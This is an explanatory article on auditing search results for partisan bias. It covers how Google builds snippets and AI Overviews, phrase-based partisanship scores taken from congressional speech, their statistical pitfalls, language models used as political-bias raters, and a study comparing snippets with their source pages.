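# Auditing search results for partisan bias and scoring snippets by party probability

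## What an audit of search results measures

Researchers audit a search engine for partisan bias by collecting the results pages it returns for political queries, scoring what appears on them, and checking whether the scores favour one party. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) dates the first audit of Google Search to 2013. In that audit, researchers tested whether different users got different results, not whether the results favoured a party. Much of the work since then concerns Google and the United States, so "partisan" usually means Democratic or Republican.

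Search engines attract this attention because many people get their news through them and trust the results. Robertson and colleagues cite surveys in which people sought more news through search engines than through social media, and in which most users thought the rankings unbiased, accurate and fair. The top three results get over half of all clicks, and the first page gets three quarters. Experiments suggest that the order of results can sway undecided voters, so a partisan tilt near the top of the page could matter a good deal. Whether an auditor finds a tilt depends on which of the page's many parts they score.

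### What a results page contains

Automated programs called crawlers download web pages in advance, and a search engine analyses them and stores what it finds in a very large database, the index. When someone types a query, the engine looks for matching pages in the index, not on the live web, and ranks them. Google says in its guide for website owners that relevance depends on hundreds of factors. These can include the user's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. Some pages are never ranked, because a site's owner may forbid crawling and Google does not promise to index every page it crawls. An outsider who notices that an article is missing from the results therefore can't easily tell whether it ranked badly or was never in the index.

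Google's results page still lists plain blue links. Each of these text results has a title that links to the page, the name of the site, and a snippet, the one to three lines of text that summarise the page. Around them Google places images, videos, maps, suggested questions, fact panels and boxes of news stories. Robertson and colleagues collected results pages in the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and found 14 types of component. The average page held about 15 items, counting each card in a news box separately; the shortest had 7 and the longest 25. News boxes and fact panels were prominent in the top positions, so an audit that records only the blue links misses some of the most visible political content on the page.

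Since 2024, Google has also shown answers written by AI, which it calls AI Overviews. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, says in its product review *Google Search* that these answers appear at the top of the results for most US queries. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reported that some now open fully expanded above the links on desktop computers.

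The AI answer still depends on the ordinary ranking. According to Google's account, reproduced in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), the system checks that the ranked results are relevant to the query, then passes snippets from them to the language model as the basis for its answer. The model may also run related searches, which Google calls "query fan-out", and the finished answer links to pages that support it. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Any partisan lean in the ranking or the snippets could carry over into the answer. But the answer may also draw on pages that the user's own query would not have returned, which makes a lean harder to trace to its source.

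### How Google makes snippets

Search engines used to take the snippet from the meta description, a short summary that a page's author writes into the page's code. Some pages had no description or a misleading one, so search engines began to select passages from the pages themselves. According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, Google now builds snippets mainly from the page's content, choosing whatever best fits the search, and uses the meta description when that describes the page more accurately. One page can therefore have different snippets for different queries. An article on firearms law might show one sentence for the query "gun rights" and another for "gun violence".

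*Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), the main audit of snippets, found that Google's algorithm is much more likely to select text near the beginning of a page. The algorithm also draws on hidden text, such as image descriptions, so a snippet can contain words that a reader who clicks through won't see.

Responsibility for a snippet is therefore divided. The publisher wrote the words, Google's algorithm selected them, and the searcher's query influenced the selection. Publishers can also cap a snippet's length, keep particular passages out of it or block it altogether, while Google says it cannot edit snippets by hand for individual sites. Responsibility is divided differently for an AI Overview, because the model composes its own sentences and may use a loaded phrase that appears on none of the pages it links to.

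### Why outsiders need audits

An algorithm audit tests a system from outside by varying its inputs and recording its outputs. Robertson and colleagues trace the logic to research on hiring discrimination, in which investigators varied one detail of a job application, such as the applicant's race, and checked whether the employer still called back. An auditor of a search engine varies the query, location, account or browsing history. Of the 62 audits of public algorithms that Bandy (2021) reviewed in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, 25 examined search, more than any other kind of system.

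Bandy sorts the audits by how they got their data. Researchers can read the code, collect outputs with automated queries, build synthetic users (automated browser profiles that pose as people), or recruit real people to run the searches. Another, riskier method uses synthetic users whose actions affect the real system and may affect other users. Reading the code would be the most direct method, but Google's ranking code is proprietary, so auditors of Google work from its outputs.

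Robertson and colleagues recruited 187 people and had them install a browser extension that ran each query in a normal window and an incognito window at the same time. The incognito window does not use the person's stored cookies, so a difference between the two pages suggests personalisation. Results can change from one hour to the next, so if the searches had run at different times, such a change could have been mistaken for an effect of the user's history.

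Google disputes that its ranking is opaque. In a submission to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Google (2026) pointed to the extensive guidance it publishes, including a manual of more than 180 pages for the people it pays to rate its results. The manual describes what Google wants its algorithms to reward, above all trustworthiness, but an outsider can't use it to work out why one article outranked another for a given query on a given day. Google also concedes in the submission that it adjusts its algorithms continuously and that "not every tweak merits a blog post or video".

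The CMA was not satisfied, and its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, in AI features as well as in the traditional list, and to be more open about how it ranks them. Google must also warn publishers of some changes at least 30 business days ahead where they could act to reduce the effect, and at least 15 where a change may shift rankings significantly and Google can explain what is changing and why (CMA, 2026). The CMA wrote these rules to protect publishers rather than political parties, but dated notices would also help auditors.

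Google's search changes over time, so an audit from 2018 is evidence about Google as it was in 2018. Even when changes are announced, their effects can be hard to separate. Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, reported that in November 2026 Google switched the default model in AI Mode, its conversational form of search, two days into a major ranking update. The new model also began to answer the hardest AI Overview questions. An auditor who saw AI answers shift that week would have struggled to tell which change was responsible.

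### Text, websites and mentions

Auditors who agree on all of this still score different things.

Some audits score the text on the results page. Hu and colleagues did this with a list of words and phrases that one party's politicians use much more than the other's. Republicans say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax", so a snippet containing "death tax" scores as Republican, whoever published it.

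Other auditors ignore the wording and score the website behind each link. Each site gets a single number, which might be based on the party of the people who share its links, and that number applies to every article on the site. A link to Fox News then counts as right-leaning and a link to MSNBC as left-leaning. This method is quick and works even for pages with no political vocabulary. But it counts a neutral news-agency report as conservative if the link leads to a conservative site's copy.

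An audit can also count how often results mention each party or issue. Suppose the first page of results for a query about a state budget names Republicans fourteen times and Democrats six. Republicans are more visible on that page, but the count doesn't show whether this helps them, because it includes praise and blame alike.

A single result can come out differently on all three measures. For example, a Fox News story might have the snippet "Democrats' bill on gun violence stalls". The website leans right, but the phrase "gun violence" leans left because Democratic politicians favour it. The snippet mentions only the Democrats, and the news is bad for them. In real search results, Hu and colleagues found that their scores for individual pages did not correlate strongly with existing ratings of the host websites. They had expected this, because the pages a search returns are not a representative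 sample of a whole site. An audit of websites therefore can't simply confirm or refute an audit of wording.

### Lean, cause and intent

In public arguments about search bias, people often conflate three claims: that the results lean towards a party, that the ranking causes the lean, and that someone at the company intended it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and each is harder to establish than the one before.

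To measure partisan lean in search results, an auditor needs a score, a defensible set of queries and a baseline, meaning the distribution of results that would count as unbiased. People disagree about what counts as unbiased. The queries can also distort the measurement, because searching for "death tax" is in effect a request for pages that use that phrase. Hu and colleagues therefore deleted the query's words from each text before scoring it.

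To tell whether the ranking causes a partisan lean, an audit has to compare the results with the articles the engine could have shown. If the index holds 100 relevant articles on a topic and 70 of them lean left, a first page with seven left-leaning results out of ten has the same left-leaning share as the index. An engine that picked articles at random would do the same on average. The order of the results can also change the lean a reader sees. If each left-leaning result scores -1 and each right-leaning result scores 1, the ten results average -0.4. When left-leaning articles fill the top three places, a reader who stops there sees an average of -1, and the extra -0.6 comes from the order. If the same ten results were reordered to put right-leaning articles in those places, that reader would see an average of 1. Auditors call the part of the lean that comes from the order "ranking bias."

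Comparing the top of a results page with the rest of it captures only part of the ranking. When the engine picks ten results from 100 articles, that choice is also a ranking decision, but the auditor doesn't see the other 90 articles. A ranking can also produce a partisan lean without using politics. If it ranks newer articles higher and one side's outlets publish faster, the results will tilt towards that side.

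An audit of search results cannot establish whether a bias was intended, because an accident of design can produce the same pattern. Evidence of intent has to come from the people involved, through internal documents, testimony or records of who decided what. Of the snippets that Hu and colleagues could score, 54–58% carried stronger partisan language than the page they came from. They proposed that the likely cause is that the algorithm favours the opening of a page and its hidden descriptions, where writers tend to put their most partisan language. They observed both tendencies but could not change either one to see whether the effect went away, so the explanation is plausible but untested. They thought it extremely unlikely that Google had designed the effect. Snippets amplified partisan language about as often for left-leaning queries as for right-leaning ones, which supports their view,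 since an effect designed to help one party would probably be less even.

Google usually responds to accusations of intentional bias by saying that software ranks the results. It does, but people wrote the software, and Google also describes taking "manual action" against sites that seriously break its rules, which can include removing a page from the index. So Google does make deliberate decisions about particular sites, though these need not be political. A regulator such as the CMA is more likely to find out whether bias is intentional than an academic with a browser extension, because it can use formal powers to gather evidence from inside the company.

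### The evidence auditors have gathered

The most formal work measures wording. Hu and colleagues subtract a phrase's frequency in Democratic text from its frequency in Republican text and divide by the sum of the two, which gives a score from -1 (only Democrats use the phrase) to 1 (only Republicans do). They then average these scores over each snippet and over the page it summarises. A phrase's score can also be converted into the probability that a speaker who uses it is a Republican, assuming both parties were equally likely beforehand. Studies that score websites by who shares their links can better separate the effect of ranking from the supply of available pages. Repeated crawls around elections show how results change over weeks or months, while synthetic users and recordings from real people's browsers test whether results depend on who is searching. None of these methods can show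 whether readers notice a lean or respond to it. Human ratings and experiments address those questions. Campaign groups have produced some of the most widely quoted figures by counting the outlets that appear in results, and those figures depend heavily on the baseline each group chose.

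## Partisanship defined as the probability of party affiliation

The phrase scores that Hu and colleagues applied to Google's snippets grew out of research on speeches in the US Congress, where every speaker's party is on record. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) gave that research an exact definition of partisanship as the extent to which a listener could infer a speaker's party from a single phrase. If both parties use phrases in the same proportions, the listener learns nothing about the speaker's party, and partisanship is at its minimum.

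### From a phrase to a probability

Take one phrase. Write qR for its share of everything Republicans say and qD for its share of everything Democrats say. Now imagine a listener who knows both shares and who, before hearing anything, thinks the speaker equally likely to belong to either party. After hearing the phrase, the listener should believe the speaker is a Republican with probability

ρ = qR / (qR + qD)

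This is Bayes' rule with even prior odds. For the Congress of 2015–16, Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that "gun violence" made up 3 of every 100,000 Republican phrases and 74 of every 100,000 Democratic ones. Its ρ is 3/77, about 0.04, so the listener would be 96% sure the speaker was a Democrat. Both parties used "American people" more often, at 327 per 100,000 for Republicans and 205 for Democrats. Its ρ is 0.61, which is only weak evidence that the speaker was a Republican.

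Doubling ρ and subtracting 1 gives γ, the phrase score of Hu and colleagues, who write PrR and PrD for the two shares:

γ = 2ρ - 1 = (qR - qD) / (qR + qD)

The phrase "gun violence" has a γ of -0.92, and "American people" has a γ of 0.23. Auditors also apply this ratio to websites, using the people who share links instead of the politicians who speak phrases.

The partisanship of speech as a whole, π, is the probability that the listener can expect to assign to the speaker's true party after one phrase. It averages over both parties and over all the phrases each might say:

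π = ½ Σ qR × ρ + ½ Σ qD × (1 - ρ)

Suppose the vocabulary has only two phrases, and Republicans say "death tax" 80% of the time and "estate tax" 20% of the time, while Democrats do the reverse. Then ρ, the probability that the speaker is a Republican given the phrase, is 0.8 for "death tax" and 0.2 for "estate tax". When the speaker is a Republican, the listener assigns the correct party a probability of 0.8 in 80% of cases and 0.2 in the other 20%. The average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. It is the same for a Democrat, so π is 0.68. If both parties spoke identically, π would be 0.5, and if they shared no phrases, it would be 1.

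π is the average probability the listener assigns to the speaker's true party, not the share of correct guesses. In this example π is 68%, but a listener who always named the likelier party would be right 80% of the time. Gentzkow and colleagues speak loosely of "correctly guessing" a speaker's party, but their formula gives the average probability.

π equals one half plus half the weighted average of γ², the squared phrase score, where each phrase is weighted by its average share of the two parties' speech. In the example, γ is 0.6 or -0.6, so γ² is always 0.36 and π is 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68. Squaring the scores causes most of the problems that arise when researchers estimate π from real data.

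Neither ρ nor γ depends on how common a phrase is. Gentzkow and colleagues therefore rank phrases by how much the listener's expected belief would change if the phrase disappeared from the vocabulary. By this measure, "American people" is among the ten most Republican phrases of 2015–16, alongside "radical Islam", which Republicans used 22 times per 100,000 phrases and Democrats almost never. A lexicon that keeps the phrases with the most extreme γ would keep "radical Islam" and probably drop "American people". That seems the right choice for scoring snippets, since a reader is unlikely to take "American people" as a party signal.

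### Congressional speech since 1873

The congressional study uses the speeches in the Congressional Record from 1873 to 2016. Gentzkow and colleagues deleted very common words, reduced the rest to their stems so that "taxes" and "tax" count as one, and then cut each speech into two-word phrases. After they dropped procedural and rare phrases, 508,352 distinct phrases remained, which 7,732 speakers had used 287 million times in total.

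A listener can usually infer very little about a speaker's party from a single phrase, so the main results are for a one-minute speech, which contains about 33 phrases. In 1873–75, a listener who began with even odds could expect to assign a 54% probability to the speaker's true party after hearing such a speech. The figure was still only 57% in 1989–90 but reached 73% by 2007–09. The faster rise began around the 1994 election, when Republicans under Newt Gingrich won the House on a platform whose wording they had tested in focus groups. Gentzkow and colleagues think this new attention to persuasive language was the most likely immediate cause, though they say they cannot prove it.

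Most of the rise in partisanship came from the parties using different words for the same topic, rather than from differences in topic. But a topic can still indicate a speaker's party. In 2015–16, "climate change" made up 23 of every 100,000 phrases spoken by Republicans and 94 of every 100,000 spoken by Democrats, which gives a ρ of about 0.2, and there is no obvious Republican synonym to balance it. So a dry scientific article about climate change scores as Democratic. A snippet that an auditor finds "leans left" may simply be about a subject that Democrats bring up more often.

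The measure is good at telling the parties apart but poor at telling a moderate Republican from a hardliner, so a high ρ does not mean that a speaker is extreme. Across all sessions, the Republican-ness of members' speech correlated at 0.54 with how conservatively they voted, but the correlation fell to 0.13 once Gentzkow and colleagues controlled for party.

Later researchers tested the historical result with different models. Hofmarcher, Vávra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, reproduced the trend for Senate speech from 1981 to 2017 without giving their model party labels. The model infers topics from words that occur together and places each senator on a line according to how their wording departs from neutral wording on each topic. If the parties then separate along the line, the labels cannot have produced the separation. *Gaining Insights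 on U.S. Senate Speeches* (Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün, 2022), the first version of the work, found almost no separation before the 1990s, then a rapid increase, a peak around 2010 and a slight decline. The replication also added detail about which phrases divide the parties within each topic, and it derived the topics from the data, whereas Gentzkow and colleagues had defined 22 by hand.

In *Text Selection*, Kelly, Manela and Moreira (2019) separated the decision to use a phrase at all from the decision to repeat it. In their re-analysis, earlier spikes in partisanship came from the parties repeating different phrases, while the rise since the 1990s came from the parties choosing different phrases in the first place. This helps with scoring snippets, which have little room for repetition but can easily contain a party's chosen phrase.

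A phrase's partisan lean can also change. "American people" was one of the most Democratic phrases of 2007–08, at 230 Republican and 278 Democratic uses per 100,000, eight years before it became one of the most Republican. In 1987–88 Republicans said "minimum wage" about twice as often as Democrats. A lexicon reflects the politics of one period, so an auditor who scored this year's results with a list from 2018 would assign some phrases to the wrong party. When Hu and colleagues tried using documents from before 2008, their list filled up with issues that were no longer current.

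### Why simple estimates come out too high

Gentzkow and colleagues found that the obvious way to estimate π gives badly inflated answers when there are many phrases and little speech. That method is to count how often each party used each phrase and put the observed shares into the formula.

If the two parties speak equally often and choose phrases in the same way, the true π is 0.5. Suppose, however, that each phrase appears only twice in the record. By chance, half of the phrases will come once from each party, a quarter twice from Republicans and a quarter twice from Democrats. The estimated γ is 0 for the evenly split half and 1 or -1 for the rest. Squaring turns both 1 and -1 into 1, so these errors do not cancel. The average of γ² is therefore 0.5 and the estimated π is 0.75, although the parties speak identically.

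More speech reduces the error, but slowly. If each phrase occurs n times, the false addition to π is 1/(2n), so ten occurrences give an estimate of 0.55 and fifty give 0.51. Even an error of one percentage point would be several times larger than the true effect of a phrase in 1873. A speech of 33 phrases that year moved the listener only from 50% to 54%, so a single phrase must have moved them by something like a tenth of a percentage point.

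In the real data, the error also changed over time with the amount of speech on record, so the simple estimates misrepresent the historical trend. They imply that congressional language was much more partisan in the past and that the recent increase is small. An earlier index by other researchers, based on correlations between phrases and party, had suggested a similar pattern. Dropping rare phrases did not remove the bias, which remained significant even when Gentzkow and colleagues excluded 99% of phrases.

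They use two remedies. The first, the leave-out estimator, takes each speaker in turn, calculates ρ from everyone else's speech, and applies those values to the phrases the speaker used. In the example above, a phrase used twice now has one other user, so the listener is certain of the speaker's party, rightly if the other user shares it and wrongly if not. When party makes no difference to speech, the two cases are equally likely and the average is 0.5, the correct value. The method is simple, but it cannot adjust for other differences between speakers, such as region, and it does not produce reliable scores for individual phrases.

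Gentzkow and colleagues' preferred remedy is a penalised estimator. It fits a model in which a phrase's popularity depends on the speaker's party, state, region, gender and chamber, and on whether the party holds the majority. The fitting procedure applies a penalty for every party difference in the model. A difference stays at zero unless it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty, so a phrase is not treated as Republican just because two Republicans happened to say it. To make the calculation feasible with half a million phrases, they used an approximation that lets separate computers handle separate phrases.

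Gentzkow and colleagues tested both remedies by randomly reassigning party labels to speakers and running each estimator again. With random labels the true π is 0.5 in every year, so any excess is bias. The simple estimator gave values far above 0.5, and these rose and fell in step with its estimates for the real parties, which is strong evidence that the history of partisanship it produced was mostly noise. Both remedies gave values close to 0.5. They also passed a second test, in which the researchers learned the scores from four fifths of the speakers and tested them on the remaining fifth. The leave-out estimator probably still errs slightly upward and the penalised one slightly downward, but these errors are small compared with the rise in partisanship since the 1990s.

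Hu and colleagues built their lexicon from raw counts, with a minimum of 50 occurrences per term. A neutral phrase that occurs 50 times will get a γ above 0.28 or below −0.28 about one time in twenty by chance. The risk of a misleading score is greater if one person accounts for many of the occurrences, and these texts came from just 39 politicians. A single senator's favorite phrase could qualify as a Republican cue. "Spend percentage" and "defend proud" both have a γ of exactly 1, though it is hard to believe that anyone associates either phrase with a party.

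Chance errors in the lexicon do less damage here than they would in a study of Congress. The lexicon comes from politicians and the scored text comes from the web, so these errors are unrelated to the words in the snippets. The leave-out estimator relies on the same separation. False cues will push some snippets left and others right, and over many thousands of snippets these errors should largely cancel in the average lean. They do not cancel in measures of how strong the partisanship is, regardless of direction. Penalising the lexicon, or requiring that several politicians have used a term, would be an easy improvement.

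### Averaging cues and combining them

The text score, Γ, is the mean γ of the cues in a snippet or page. Hu and colleagues first delete the query's words from the text. They then look for two-word cues, which usually have a clearer meaning than single words, and search what remains for single-word cues, so that no word counts twice. They divide by the number of cues rather than the number of words because web pages are much longer than snippets, and dividing by words would have made every page seem only mildly partisan.

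When a snippet has one cue, Γ is a rescaled probability, like γ, so a Γ of 0.6 means the snippet has an 80% chance of coming from a Republican. This generally does not hold for snippets with more than one cue, because averaging the cues' scores does not correctly combine their evidence.

If a snippet contains three cues, each with a ρ of 0.8, their average ρ is 0.8 and Γ is 0.6. But each cue favours the Republican by odds of 4 to 1, and if the cues are independent pieces of evidence, the odds multiply to 64 to 1. A listener who put the probability at 0.8 after the first cue should therefore put it at about 0.985 after the third. Gentzkow and colleagues extend their measure to whole speeches similarly, by simulating a run of phrases and calculating what the listener would believe at the end. Averaging ρ over the 33 phrases in a one-minute speech would have made a longer speech no more informative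 than a short one.

The two methods can differ widely on real phrase scores. The odds that a cue comes from a Republican are (1 + γ)/(1 - γ). "Death tax" has a γ of 0.98, which gives odds of 99 to 1 for a Republican, and "gun safety" has a γ of -0.85, which gives odds of about 12 to 1 for a Democrat. A snippet that contains both has a Γ of 0.065, close to neutral, but multiplying the odds gives 8 to 1 for a Republican.

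| Cues in the snippet | Phrase scores γ | Text score Γ | Mean ρ | Probability of a Republican if cues are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cues with ρ = 0.8 | 0.60 each | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.985 |
| "death tax" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "death tax", "burdensome regulation" | 0.98, 0.81 | 0.895 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| "death tax", "gun safety" | 0.98, -0.85 | 0.065 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| "obamacare", "equal pay" | 0.91, -0.90 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

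The oddest result is in the third row, where adding "burdensome regulation" to "death tax" lowers Γ even though it gives the listener more reason to think the writer is a Republican. Γ falls because the new cue is weaker than the old one. In the last row, the two methods nearly agree because the cues have almost the same strength and point to opposite parties.

The average is still useful to auditors because multiplied odds are very sensitive to extreme scores. If "death tax" had scored 0.99 instead of 0.98, its odds would have doubled, and a difference that small is well within the error of the counts. A cue with a γ of exactly 1 has infinite odds, so a snippet with the phrase "spend percentage" would count as certainly Republican even if every other word came from a Democratic press release. An auditor can limit this by adding one imaginary use to each party's count. If the parties produced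 equal amounts of text, a phrase with 50 Republican uses and no Democratic ones then gets odds of 51 to 1, which is strong but finite. Averaging doesn't need this correction because a single cue can only pull the mean towards its own score.

The independence assumption also predictably overstates the combined evidence. A writer who uses "gun violence" is more likely than other Democrats to use "gun safety", because both phrases belong to the same subject, so the second phrase adds less evidence than its own odds suggest. If three cues of 0.8 always occur together, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the correct probability is 0.8, the same as the average. The correct probability for a real snippet with three such cues will usually lie between 0.8 and 0.985.

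For Google's snippets, the choice matters less than the table might suggest, because the average snippet in Hu and colleagues' data has only one or two cues. It matters much more for full pages, which average 30 to 52 cues, because multiplying that many odds would make almost every page look certain to come from one party or the other. Γ is best understood as the average slant of the loaded words in a text, which is a reasonable thing to measure but doesn't identify who wrote the text.

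### What the probability takes for granted

Even for a single cue, ρ is a probability only under certain conditions, one of which is that everyone belongs to one of two parties. A British news agency or a libertarian blog still gets a place on the scale from Republican to Democrat, because no score means "neither".

The even prior odds are also a convention. Suppose two thirds of the people who write about a topic are Democrats and the rest are Republicans. The prior odds are then 2 to 1 against a Republican, and a cue with a ρ of 0.8 only brings them to 2 to 1 in favour, a probability of 0.67. Even odds are still sensible for an audit because they make the score depend only on the wording, but the score then doesn't measure the actual share of Republicans among people who write such snippets.

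The most doubtful assumption is that politicians' speech is a good guide to the language of the web. Hu and colleagues credit their method to Gentzkow and Shapiro's *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), which measured newspapers by comparing their language with that of congressional Republicans and Democrats. Politicians produce a lot of text and their party is known, so nobody has to label anything by hand. But journalists quote politicians they disagree with, and a lexicon cannot distinguish quotation, sarcasm or denial from endorsement, so "There is no death tax" scores as Republican. The press may also have partisan phrases that politicians seldom use, and the lexicon will miss them.

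A lexicon that correctly identifies the direction of a text's slant still doesn't show how the text expresses it. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, point out that two pieces of news can be equally slanted when one mostly supports its own side and the other mostly criticises its opponents. A lexicon could also be excellent at recognising politicians but mediocre at recognising media slant, and an auditor can't discover this by testing it on more politicians.

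### Classifiers and language models as scorers

An auditor can train a classifier to estimate the probability of party affiliation for a whole text, rather than combining phrase scores by a fixed rule. Training requires many texts by authors whose party is known. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, each phrase has a weight that is added to the logarithm of the odds, and training sets all the weights together. If "gun violence" and "gun safety" usually appear in the same texts, training divides the weight between them, so the classifier does not have to treat them as independent. A neural network can also learn from word order, which gives it a chance of distinguishing "no death tax" from "death tax".

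A large language model already contains much of what such a classifier needs. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the open model Llama 3.1 8B and trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal activity. One direction in that activity separated Republican from Democratic text with an AUC of 0.945, meaning that a randomly chosen Republican text scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time.

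The AUC, however, measures only how well a classifier ranks texts, and a probability also has to be the right size. Squaring every probability a classifier produced, so that 0.9 became 0.81 and 0.5 became 0.25, would make the probabilities wrong without changing the AUC. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are by Republicans, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, the auditor groups texts that were not used in training by their predicted probability and compares that probability with the actual share of Republicans in each group. If the two differ, the auditor can correct the scores with a curve fitted to the comparison. Probabilities calculated by multiplying odds would usually be overconfident, for the reason given above.

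A classifier trained on 60% Republican texts will give a text with no political content a probability of about 0.6 of being Republican, because that was the Republican share in training. Dividing its odds by 1.5 restores the even prior. Calibration on congressional tweets also does not carry over to snippets from news sites, many of which have no partisan author. This problem is harder to fix because those snippets have no true party to check against, so the auditor has to rely on what readers would infer.

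Researchers can also ask a language model to rate a text. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4o rate segments of American television news from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), trained a neural network on those ratings, and used it to score more than 400,000 episodes. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of trained human raters, and four other models did about as well.

The ratings seem to reflect things that a word list would miss, including whether a text supports or attacks a party, which γ cannot measure. Dutta and colleagues labelled each segment for eight features, such as blaming one party or reinforcing its views, and found that these explained 73% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings. Other things equal, a segment that reinforced Republican views scored about 17 points further to the right, while inflammatory language by itself moved the rating by about one point.

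A rating on this scale is a judgement of how conservative the text sounds, so a rating of 80 does not mean an 80% probability that the speaker is a Republican. The five models differed in their average lean and in how widely they spread their ratings, although all of them reproduced the main differences between stations. Comparing stations with one model is therefore fairly safe, but treating 50 as neutral is riskier because the neutral point may shift with the model, and an audit for partisan bias depends on that point.

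Language models did much worse in other tests. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, gave nine models 12,000 news articles, divided equally among three labels from the media-rating company AllSides, and asked them to label each article. Guessing would get a third right. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 48%, and the weakest was barely above chance. The commercial models labeled far too many articles centrist, so an auditor who relied on such a rater would tend to underestimate the partisan lean of search results. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have since replaced them, so the figures are not a limit on what language models can do.

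The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Cable news is often openly partisan, and a model can agree well with human raters there by getting the order roughly right. Kennedy and colleagues used written news and required each model to match AllSides' exact boundaries between left, centre and right. A model could rank the articles quite well and still fail because it labelled only the extreme cases "left" or "right". They also concede that their instructions may not have matched the guidance behind the original labels. Written articles are the closer comparison for an audit of snippets, although snippets are shorter and contain fewer clues.

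Most of the commercial models in that test largely agreed with one another but disagreed with the labels. So an auditor who gets the same answer from several models can't conclude that it is right, since the models may all make the same mistake. Agreement with people is better evidence, though it also has limits. Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, compared several models with human labels of political bias in news articles. GPT came closest to the human labels overall without any training examples, but people and models still differed systematically on what counts as slanted.

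The practical remedy is to have people label a random part of the data and use those labels to correct the rest. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric study of how to use such labels, used four OpenAI models and several prompts to sort 10,000 congressional bills by policy topic. Conclusions about the bills changed with the model and the prompt. The study also derives a correction that needs correct labels for only 5% of a sample, or 250 bills out of 5,000. Dutta and colleagues applied a similar correction to their analysis of television. The effects of all six features concerned with attitudes to the parties kept their direction, but the correction raised the estimated effect of reinforcing Republican views from 17 points to 21.

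## Snippets compared with the pages they summarise

Hu and colleagues used these phrase scores to check whether Google's snippets carry the same partisan slant as the pages they come from. The page serves as the baseline, so the auditor doesn't have to decide what an unbiased results page would look like. This is easier than testing whether Google favours a party, but it doesn't answer that question, because snippets could exaggerate the slant of both left-leaning and right-leaning pages on every results page without helping either side.

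### Collecting the snippets

To build the lexicon, Hu and colleagues downloaded speeches and letters by 20 Democrats and 19 Republicans from Vote Smart, a website that collects information about American politicians. The 39 included Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and all the leaders of both parties in Congress. The researchers discarded documents at random until each party had the same number, then scored the words and phrases in the rest. After they dropped rare terms, 69,901 remained. The average score was close to zero, so the list as a whole favours neither party.

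Most of these terms are barely partisan, and a reader is unlikely to notice them. The researchers therefore kept only the most partisan terms on each side. They ran the analysis twice, once with the top 15% of the list (9,990 terms) and once with the top 10% (6,654 terms), so most of their results are ranges. They also tried the top 5%, but too few snippets contained any of those terms.

The query set combined the names of 3,520 politicians with phrases from the lexicon. Two Americans familiar with politics read the strongly partisan two-word phrases, dropped those that made no sense as searches and completed others, so that "sanctity life" became "sanctity of life". Random sampling then reduced the list to 1,050 phrases, balanced between left and right.

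The researchers entered all 4,570 queries, along with the suggestions Google's autocomplete offered for them, into Google between 13 and 30 October 2018, shortly before that year's midterm elections. They collected 88,745 results pages. Autocomplete suggestions come from real searches, which makes the collection more realistic, but it still started from politicians' names and loaded phrases, so it doesn't represent what people usually type when they look for political news.

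They then downloaded the page behind each ordinary link that had a snippet and excluded pages with fewer than 300 characters, which left 820,795 snippet-page pairs. Before scoring, they deleted each query word separately, so after a search for "gun control" the word "gun" disappears and "gun violence" no longer counts as a cue. This probably removes some real partisan language along with words that only repeat the query.

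### Amplified, weakened and flipped

The relative score, Δ, compares the text scores (Γ) of a snippet and its page. It measures how much further the snippet leans in the page's own direction:

Δ = Γ(snippet) - Γ(page), if the page's score is zero or above

Δ = Γ(page) - Γ(snippet), if the page's score is below zero

The order of subtraction changes so that a positive Δ always means the snippet leans further the same way as its page, whichever way that is. Some invented scores show how this works:

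| Page score | Snippet score | Δ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Amplified |
| -0.70 | -0.40 | -0.30 | Weakened |
| 0.30 | -0.80 | -1.10 | Flipped |
| 0.10 | -0.50 | -0.60 | Flipped |
| -0.50 | -0.55 | 0.05 | Unchanged |

The weakened snippet summarises a left-leaning page, so Δ is -0.70 minus -0.40, or -0.30. The snippet still leans left, but less than the page does. A Δ below -1 always means the snippet leans the opposite way to its page. If Δ is between -1 and 0, the snippet may have weakened or flipped the slant, so the researchers also checked whether the two scores had the same sign. They treated any Δ between -0.1 and 0.1 as unchanged because a reader would hardly notice such a small difference.

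Of the snippets that could be scored, 54–58% amplified the page's slant, 19–24% flipped it and 3–4% weakened it. The rest left it unchanged. Snippet scores still tended to rise with page scores, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for the longer list of cues and 0.63 for the shorter one.

These percentages exclude most pairs, because a pair can be scored only if the snippet and the page each contain at least one cue. Only 33% of pairs met that condition under the longer list and 17% under the shorter one. Amplified snippets therefore made up about 18–19% of all collected pairs under the longer list and 9–10% under the shorter one.

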